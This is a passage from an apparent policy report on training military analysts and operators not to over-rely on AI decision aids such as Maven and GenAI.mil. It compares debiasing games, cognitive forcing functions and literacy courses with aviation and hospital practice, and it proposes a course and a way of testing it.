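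*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two such games with instructional videos. Unlike the videos, the games gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes. According to the abstract, the games reduced participants' bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered.

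The game's advantage was sometimes small. In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2016), the game reduced three biases by about 32% at first and 24% later, compared with 25% and 19% for the video. The biases were judging by typicality, giving too much weight to one piece of information, and assuming that other people think as one does. An armed force with a million chatbot users might reasonably choose the video if it is much cheaper to distribute.

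People who do better on a test of bias may not make better decisions at work, so Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested 290 graduate students on a business case that didn't mention bias. Some students happened to play the game before doing the case in one of their courses, and others played it afterwards. According to *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In the students' version, a motor-racing team must decide whether to enter a race after a series of engine failures. The story makes racing look attractive, but the data show that the engine is almost certain to fail.

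According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 19% less likely to choose the worse option, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* gives 29% for the same study. Either figure is a moderate effect, and it was as strong in students who had trained at least 43 days earlier as in those who had trained 11 days earlier. The timetable decided who trained first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

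A 2024 PsyPost article acknowledges that this was a single field experiment. It also argues that the training didn't make people overcorrect, because trained students were more likely to choose the best option. But the best option was to withdraw from the race, so a student whom the game had made more cautious about everything would have chosen it too. To rule out overcorrection, the researchers would need a second case in which the attractive option was correct.

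The games didn't teach people about automation, and the racing case involved no advice from a computer. Training against confirmation bias could still help an analyst whose chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit the analyst's first guess. It is reasonable to predict that a trained analyst would be more likely to ask for reports that contradict the guess. Someone could test this by giving one of the games to half of the participants in an experiment like Batista and Griffiths's.

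### Making people decide first

Designers can change when the user sees the advice instead of trying to change the user. "Cognitive forcing functions" are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. An interface might require an analyst to label an object before seeing the detector's label, or to give a reason for accepting the detector's label. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

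These steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). However, the designs that reduced it most tended to be the ones that people found frustrating or cumbersome. An armed force that chose between interfaces by asking soldiers which they preferred could easily choose the less effective one. A force that chose the more effective one would have to stop units from switching it off.

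The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure by questionnaire. An average improvement could therefore hide a group of operators who enter anything just to reach the next screen.

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't guarantee that people will keep a correct one. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' robot experiment always answered first and still reversed their answer in more than half of the cases where the robot disagreed, though they couldn't look at the image again.

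Labelling an object first slows some jobs more than others. If it adds 15 seconds, it uses about a fifth of the time available to an operator with 72 seconds per decision. For a staff reviewing 1,000 planned targets over two days, it adds a little over four hours of work in total. The staff could avoid most of this extra work by requiring a first answer only for targets that would be dangerous to get wrong, or for a random one in ten. But operators who know which cases require a first answer may be less careful with the others.

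### AI literacy courses

Officials propose courses in AI literacy more often than any other remedy for over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users what AI systems can and can't do, and correcting specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a language model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. It adds that published test scores mean little to most users. Someone who knows that a model got 85% on a well-known examination still doesn't know how often it will misread a field report. The paper suggests giving people simple descriptions of how a model is likely to behave, much like posting a detector's local test results beside the screen.

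*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a way of teaching people about language models by having them play the part of one. Afterwards the trained group averaged 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The trained group did better on understanding data, AI concepts, and the strengths and weaknesses of AI. The two groups scored about the same on recognising AI persuasion and on its influence, the two parts of the scale closest to resisting bad advice.

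A gain of this kind shows that people learned what the course taught, but not that they would accept fewer wrong answers. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little AI knowledge followed AI advice more often than people with none. A course could also leave people more confident without making them more accurate, as access to a chatbot did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Instructors can detect this by asking trainees how sure they are of each answer and comparing their confidence with the share they get right.

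### How the effects compare

The results are easiest to compare as the percentage by which each measure reduced the error it targeted.

| Measure | Error counted | Without it | With it | Reduction | Delay before test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training | Overlooking the next missed alarm | 80% of people | 18% | 77% | Same session |
| Missed alarms in training | Following a false diagnosis | 74% of people overall | About the same | None found | Same session |
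| One early false diagnosis | Following a later one | 20% of people | 5% | 78% | Same session |
| Briefing on both kinds of error | Obeying false instructions | 64% of instructions | 43% | 33% | Same session |
| Game about bias | Bias score | – | – | At least 24% | Two months or more |
| Game about bias | Choosing the worse option in a business case | – | – | 19% or 29% | From days to weeks |

Seeing a failure looks most effective, but researchers tested it less severely than the games. They measured its effect within hours, on the same machine and the same kind of failure, whereas they tested the games weeks later, on problems that players hadn't seen before. Under a test as severe as that, the effect of failure training might be much smaller.

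The best-replicated finding is that people check a function more after they have seen it fail. Several experiments in Berlin support this, although they all used versions of the same simulation and tested mostly engineering students. The finding that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in also recurs across these experiments. Results on accountability are mixed. The games reduced bias in more than one laboratory experiment, but the evidence that they improve decisions outside the laboratory comes from only one field experiment.

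None of these trials used serving military personnel with a system already in service. The professional pilots came closest, and accountability had no significant effect on them.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Most of the figures in the table measure how often people followed wrong advice. Skitka's experiment, for example, counted omission and commission errors but not correct instructions that students ignored. A person can avoid every commission error by rejecting all advice, so a trial that counts only commission errors can make a harmful training course look successful.

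A course that teaches only suspicion is likely to make trainees reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Hearing many stories about AI failures doesn't help them tell the two apart if they don't learn how to recognise a failure. Trust also falls faster than it recovers. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust dropped sharply after one false diagnosis and, even after many correct ones, remained below that of students who had seen no failure. Such caution is wasteful unless the detector is poor.

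*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers need to count both kinds of mistake, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. Participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but didn't make them better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

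The next table compares two invented courses. Trainees judge 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, before and after each course.

| | Before training | After a course in suspicion | After a course in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| Total mistakes | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| Discrimination score | 25 | 25 | 55 |

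The discrimination score is the percentage of wrong outputs that trainees rejected minus the percentage of right outputs that they rejected. Someone who rejects outputs at random scores about 0, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 100. The score is 30 − 5 = 25 before training, 60 − 35 = 25 after the course in suspicion, and 60 − 5 = 55 after the course in checking. The two courses would tie if an examiner counted only the wrong outputs that trainees accepted. But the course in suspicion led trainees to reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones, so only the course in checking made them better at telling the two apart.

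Suspicion may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a correct one. In this test, the course in suspicion prevented six commission errors but caused 24 extra rejections of correct outputs, or four for each error prevented. But one output in five was wrong in the test. If only one in 100 is wrong in service, and trainees behave as they did in the test, the course would prevent three commission errors over 1,000 outputs and cause 297 extra rejections, or 99 for each error prevented.

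Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejected target goes to a second analyst for ten minutes, preventing the three errors takes about 50 hours of extra work, which is little compared with the lives of three buildings full of civilians. If a rejection means ignoring a real warning of an incoming missile, the same course could get a crew killed. Examiners therefore need to report each error rate as well as the combined score, so that a commander can weigh them for the job the trainees will do.

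Even this test would not measure omission errors, because it includes only items the system has flagged. Examiners would have to add scenes in which the detector draws no box, some with a launcher and some without, and count how many of the launchers trainees find. The Berlin students who had learned to look for missed alarms still followed false diagnoses, so trainees who do well on one half of the test would still need to take the other.

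## How armed forces, airlines and hospitals train people to use automation and AI

Armed forces already teach cadets, analysts and office staff to use AI, often in short courses that concentrate on operating the software. Airlines and hospitals have had longer to see how automating part of a job affects people's skills, and some of their ways of testing those skills would suit a targeting cell.

### Courses for chatbot and Maven users

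The largest group of users works with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told all staff to learn the system and use it in their daily work, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Live and on-demand training is free. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for the training and that there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The portal then had 1.5 million users, 30 times as many.

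Michael compared the rules for using AI to those for using a web browser. Such rules tell staff what they may not do with a tool, but don't help them judge whether its answers are right. The Department of War describes the sessions as "designed to build confidence in using AI". This is an odd priority, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot made people more confident even though half of its answers were wrong. Some sessions go further, such as a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base that covered model behaviour as well as prompts and AI agents, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*.

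The White House's June order for an AI curriculum set a deadline in early October. On 7 December, Graham (2026), in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, reported that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was still working on "very basic" requirements, though these may be a separate effort. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants recruits who already have AI skills and is giving its current staff new training, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Want to join NGA?*

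Army instructors at Fort Leavenworth began developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators early this year. The head of the training plan said the Army was fielding Maven "so fast" that training had to follow as quickly as possible (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). The Army also ran a week-long pilot course for instructors from 11 training centres to produce "builders" who can make new tools inside Maven for commanders (U.S. Army, *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*).

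*Course Syllabus — SL 1* (2026), a draft bearing the name of U.S. Army Europe and Africa, describes in detail what an eight-hour Maven course might contain. It is labeled "unofficial" and appears on a non-government domain, so actual courses may differ.

| Part of the day | Minutes |
|---|---|
| What Maven is, and basic data literacy | 60 |
| Logging in and finding a project | 60 |
| Tables, filters and dashboards | 60 |
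| Status updates and forms | 60 |
| Charts | 60 |
| Exploring and exporting data | 60 |
| Putting a question to the AI, and the limits of its answers | 45 |
| Classification markings and export rules | 45 |
| Practical test | 30 |

The test has six tasks, and trainees must pass five. They have to find out who owns a set of data and when it was last updated, which are good habits for anyone who might come across an entry like the one for the school in Minab. But none of the tasks includes a wrong AI output, so a soldier could pass without ever having rejected a false label. According to a note for trainees, the exercise "tests interface use, not trusting the AI output".

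A companion draft, U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Program of Instruction* (2026), sets out 25 courses. Specialists in intelligence or fires (artillery and other long-range weapons) would train for 112 hours, 80 of them on building data products. AI engineers would have a compulsory two-hour safety seminar, two hours on problems that include detecting hallucinations, and more time on attacking their own tools to find weaknesses. People who build AI tools would therefore get far more practice at finding the tools' errors than soldiers who rely on them after taking only the basic course.

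### West Point and the staff college

According to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, every first-year cadet from the Class of 2029 onwards takes AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. All cadets also take CY305, in which they do projects with generative AI. They can also take courses in programming, data engineering and building AI models, or minor in AI.

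The Class of 2029, the first required to take AI105, arrived in the summer of 2025. Kahn and colleagues had tested their cadets that May, so the course can't explain why those cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. West Point could now give the same test to the Class of 2029 and the class before it. This would cost almost nothing, but it would be a weaker comparison than assigning cadets at random, because the classes may differ in other ways.

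At the Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, instructors begin a new AI elective by asking how many students know how their rifle works. They want officers to understand how developers build and train a model, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. The comparison is incomplete, because a soldier on a range can see where the bullet went, but an officer reading an AI summary can't see the report it omitted. The college also plans to add Maven to its core curriculum so that graduates know the software their units use.

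The Air Force has received different advice from RAND, a research organisation, which proposes "stackable certificates" that people would collect over a career (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). Short certificates would be easier to update than a degree. They would be useful to a commander only if people had to show they could catch errors, not just attend, to earn them.

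### What lawmakers and allies require

In the defence act for the 2026 financial year, Congress required the Pentagon to add AI-related security challenges to the cybersecurity training of troops and civilian employees by 18 December 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported further plans for cyber specialists in November. Such training might teach soldiers to keep secrets out of a chatbot but not to check its answers.

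The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next year's act, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would go further by making the Pentagon update its policies on AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That wording would cover Maven, which Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out. The committee's summary calls for rules on testing, human involvement, auditing and rapid retesting, but doesn't mention operators' training. The draft would also create a programme to report and analyse AI incidents, much as the Senate committee's bill would collect near misses. These provisions weren't yet law on 8 December and may have changed, because the House had a later text by then, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

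Britain, NATO and Australia have adopted principles for military AI, but the principles don't set training hours, tasks or a pass mark. The training that Britain's Ministry of Defence reports is mostly about ethics and governance. NATO bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters in 2025, so officers from many countries will now use the same system after different training. An officer who joins a NATO targeting cell has no equivalent of a pilot's licence, which a foreign airline can understand.

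### Proposals for exams and certified units

CSET has proposed a system closer to licensing, in which operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam suited to their role. Units that use AI decision support would also need regular certification and would share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Certifying units as well as people makes sense because a unit whose members all passed two years ago might now have new staff using a different model.

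Each unit would also have a responsible-AI officer, who would spread new information, improve colleagues' AI literacy and report incidents to a higher authority. The Pentagon has partly done this. Officials told GAO that the armed services and defence agencies had named or hired leads for responsible AI as one of their first steps. But a lead at a service's headquarters won't notice that one cell's detector has begun to mistake haystacks for vehicles, whereas an officer in the cell might, if given enough time and the authority to complain.

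CSET wants these officers to document system flaws and users' mistakes, as the services already do for accidents. Mackiewicz (2026) goes further in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposing that independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. That would be unworkable if every false flag counted as a failure, because one search of the hypothetical region of 10,000 buildings produced 495 of them. A board could reasonably investigate every error that a person approved and a sample of those that someone caught at the last moment.

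None of these proposals comes with a trial showing that it reduces errors. They borrow from aviation, where similar measures have a long history.

### What airlines changed after Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The crash, which Elish used as an example of how operators absorb blame, also led airlines to change what pilots practise. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the two co-pilots at the controls had not been trained to fly by hand or follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings at high altitude. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall.

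The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the software treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again. A crew who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, responding mainly to another 2009 stall accident, near Buffalo, ordered airlines to add new exercises to simulator training. Pilots now practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand after losing reliable speed readings, as happened to the crew over the Atlantic. The rule also required better training in monitoring, the job of the pilot who isn't flying. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. Also in 2019, European regulators began requiring new commercial pilots to take a course in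 upsets (extreme attitudes and stalls), with five hours of theory and three in a real aeroplane.

It isn't clear how many accidents these exercises have prevented, because crashes of this kind were already rare and airlines also replaced the speed sensors. There is better evidence on which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

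The pilots had therefore kept their manual skills better than their ability to judge what was going on. This suggests that daily practice in operating Maven won't preserve a targeting cell's ability to notice when something on the screen is wrong. The sample was small, though, and flying an aircraft isn't the same as reading intelligence.

### Licences, simulators and protected reports

Airline pilots train and take tests throughout their careers. They must qualify for each type of aircraft they fly and, in Europe, normally take a simulator check every six months. The examiner can simulate an engine or instrument failure without endangering anyone, and pilots who fail the check don't fly passengers until they pass.

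Examiners learn which failures to simulate partly from pilots' own reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States since 1976, and it removes names from reports before sharing them. The aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. If several crews report the same confusing display, an airline can recreate it in the simulator and see how other crews cope.

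Reports of faults can prevent accidents only if someone acts on them in time. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the airline's crews had reported several losses of airspeed readings at high altitude, and the airline had decided to replace the sensors. The first replacements arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft still had the old type.

An armed force could copy most of this. Analysts and operators could report near misses without fear of punishment for honest mistakes, and instructors could turn the reports into exercises. The protection would have to exclude suspected war crimes, as it excludes crimes in aviation. The Chinese ship incident would make an excellent exercise, but as far as the public knows, its lessons have spread further through leaks than through any military reporting system.

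### A fall in detection after AI arrived

Doctors have measured a loss of performance after exposure to AI, which armed forces have worried about but not measured. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on live video of the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

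The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, when the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

| Examinations | Adenoma found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

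But the study can't show that AI caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients may also have changed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Something other than the doctors' unaided skill probably changed too. Earlier trials had generally found that such software raises detection, but the third row shows that doctors using it here found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived.

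Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the software. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill practised over 2,000 examinations. The doctors would then need a reason to look carefully, rather than practice to regain a lost skill.

The study was possible only because the centres had records from before they introduced the AI. Few military units seem to have anything comparable, and Maven's staff had no baseline for human performance. A unit about to adopt a detector could first test its analysts without it, which would take a day or two and can't be done properly afterwards.

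### What hospitals have done

Hospitals have no settled remedy for such losses. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI that asks hospitals to train staff, monitor how AI tools perform locally and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and it's too early to know whether it reduces mistakes.

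An older practice in British breast screening may be more useful to armed forces. Staff who read mammograms for the National Health Service regularly take a test called PERFORMS. Each round contains 60 difficult cases with known answers, and readers can compare their results with their colleagues'. In a 2023 study using the test, Yan Chen and colleagues found that 552 readers, on average, detected 90% of the cancers and correctly cleared 76% of the other cases. An AI system scored 91% and 77% on the same cases.

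The test measures missed cancers and false alarms separately, and gives hospitals a human baseline for judging software. An intelligence agency could build a similar set from old images of sites that somebody later identified with certainty. The agency would have to keep adding new cases, or analysts would begin to remember the answers.

### European law and its military exemption

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required civilian organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, taking account of their knowledge and the setting. It didn't prescribe a course or an exam. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage literacy. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, so employers should check the amended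 wording.

The duties for high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, are more specific. Article 14 requires designers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, including AI in medical devices.

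The EU AI Act's oversight rules don't bind an army that uses a targeting system, because Article 2 excludes AI that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses can fall under the act when someone uses it for civilian purposes, so a company might have to design better oversight into the version it sells to a hospital or a border agency than into the one it sells to an army. Armed forces can still adopt the wording of Articles 14 and 26 voluntarily. "Authority" would be the most valuable word to copy, because even a trained operator can't oversee a system without being allowed to reject its output.

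### What carries over to war

Pilots usually learn within minutes whether they handled a problem well, but targeting officers may never learn whether the object they approved was a launcher. Doctors get some feedback. A laboratory can tell them whether a growth they found was an adenoma, but if they miss one, they may not find out for years. Hospitals therefore test doctors on old cases with known answers, and armed forces can test officers on past detections in the same way.

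Armies can also get known answers from their own exercises, because they know where their own vehicles are. A training centre could fly drones over 50 hidden vehicles and 50 decoys, run the detector on the footage, and then show analysts which were real. It could repeat the exercise in snow or after the supplier changes the model.

Deception by an enemy is harder to train for than a hazard such as ice, because the enemy can adapt to the analysts' checks. An enemy who learns that analysts look for warm engines can put heaters in decoys, and one who learns that they want confirmation from radar can add metal reflectors. The enemy can then fool two sensors at once, even if they are independent in ordinary conditions. Exercises should therefore include an opposing team that sees how the analysts check targets and changes its tricks between rounds. A fixed simulator scenario, however realistic,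 would teach analysts to detect outdated decoys.

Instructors have no correct answer to reveal for some judgements, such as what an enemy commander intends to do next week, and a sound prediction can still prove wrong. In an example from Pfaff's monograph, a model flags armoured vehicles oddly spread out in a valley. The soldiers suppose this could be a feint or a screen for something valuable, and they look for signals and supply traffic that would fit one explanation or the other. An instructor can assess whether trainees thought of both explanations and looked for evidence that would distinguish between them.

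*Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who have only seconds to use a proven system, such as a missile-warning aid in a cockpit, mainly need to know when to let it work. Analysts who use AI to infer an enemy's plans need to know much more about how it reached its answer. This distinction is sensible as long as the system has been proven in the conditions where it is being used, but crews can be wrong about that, as Patriot crews were in 2003.

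### Whether tempo and design matter more than training

Critics of training can argue that tempo, staffing and software decide the outcome whatever people learn on a course. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. He had good reasons to doubt it, because the system showed only a handful of missiles, when a real attack would probably have involved hundreds, and ground radar hadn't confirmed them. An equally knowledgeable officer with no radar to consult and 300 other warnings to process that day might well have passed the alarm on.

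Aviation also supports this objection. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and didn't describe it in the pilots' manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Lessons in vigilance alone would have been an inadequate response. Regulators made Boeing change the software to compare two sensors, and required pilots to train in a simulator before the aircraft returned to service.

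Improving a system's design isn't always enough to make operators trust it. Phillips-Levine and colleagues describe software that takes control of an F-16 to stop it from hitting the ground. Early versions pulled up when there was no danger, and many pilots switched the system off. They still distrusted it after engineers had made it reliable. Most crews began flying with it on only after their superiors ordered them to and newer pilots arrived.

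The effects of training and tempo can also depend on each other. The table gives invented results for a cell that tries both a course and a slower pace.

| Time per output | Wrong outputs caught before the course | Wrong outputs caught after the course |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 20% | 30% |
| 3 minutes | 25% | 65% |

At 72 seconds, the course adds only 10 percentage points, because trained people know what to check but don't have time to check it. Extra time adds only 5 points before the course, because people don't know how to use it. The course and the extra time together add 45 points. An army that tested only one of these changes would probably conclude that it wasn't worth the effort.

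The best reason to set training and procedure together is that course results can show a commander how fast a cell can work before its checks become useless. In this example, the 20 people would have to slow down from 1,000 decisions an hour to 400 to spend three minutes on each check instead of 72 seconds. Otherwise, the commander would have to find more staff, reserve the longer check for dangerous cases, or openly accept more errors. If real trained operators caught as many errors in 72 seconds as in three minutes, there would be no reason to slow down.

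When there is no extra time, as for a crew facing an incoming missile, people have to rely mostly on the system's design. The objection is strongest in such cases and much weaker for planned targets and intelligence reports, which make up a large part of what analysts and targeting cells handle.

### What a course could contain

A course based on this evidence might last a week, five times as long as the Army's planned Maven course. Trainees would learn the software beforehand.

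| Part | Hours | What trainees do | Errors that instructors plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 8 | Judge labelled images from their own region, using the detector's local test results | False labels with high scores, and correct labels on old images |
| Missed objects | 4 | Search images in which the detector has drawn no box | Real vehicles that it missed |
| Text | 8 | Check a generated summary against 40 reports and write a disclosure | Invented details, overstated claims and omitted reports |
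| Deception | 4 | Judge sites that an opposing team has prepared | Decoys that fool two sensors |
| Team exercise | 8 | Work through a list of targets at operational pace | A mixture, with long runs of correct outputs |
| Tests | 8 | Judge new cases, alone and as a team | A mixture |

Analysts could spend longer on text, and air-defence crews could use radar tracks instead. Instructors would include correct outputs that look strange, so that trainees couldn't succeed by rejecting anything unusual. Commanders and military lawyers would join the team exercise. At some point a trainee would have to decline a target the commander wanted, and the instructors would watch how both behaved.

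Before learning the answer to each case, trainees would write down what the output claimed, when somebody last observed the object, what else supported the claim, and what they decided. Someone from another team would then try to reconstruct the decision from the notes, to test whether an investigator could tell why a trainee approved a target.

The planted errors should continue after the course. Airport X-ray machines can already insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener straight after the decision. An operator who spends 72 seconds on each output handles 400 in an eight-hour shift. Four planted errors per shift would take about five minutes and give the unit 20 results for that operator after five shifts. In a strike cell, planted targets would have to stay in a separate copy of the queue with no connection to any weapon. Analysts could also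 work without the detector for one shift a month, to practise and to show whether their unaided results were getting worse.

Examiners would test people before the course, at its end and three months later, and would report missed errors, false rejections and missed objects separately. Like a pilot's rating for an aircraft type, a pass would apply to a particular system and kind of task. A major change to the model would require a short new test.

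The Pentagon could find out whether a course works without denying it to anyone. If GenAI.mil training still has a waiting list, officials could draw lots to decide who goes first, then test both groups on the same set of summaries with planted errors before the second group starts. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to show whether the trained group caught more errors and whether it also rejected more correct summaries.
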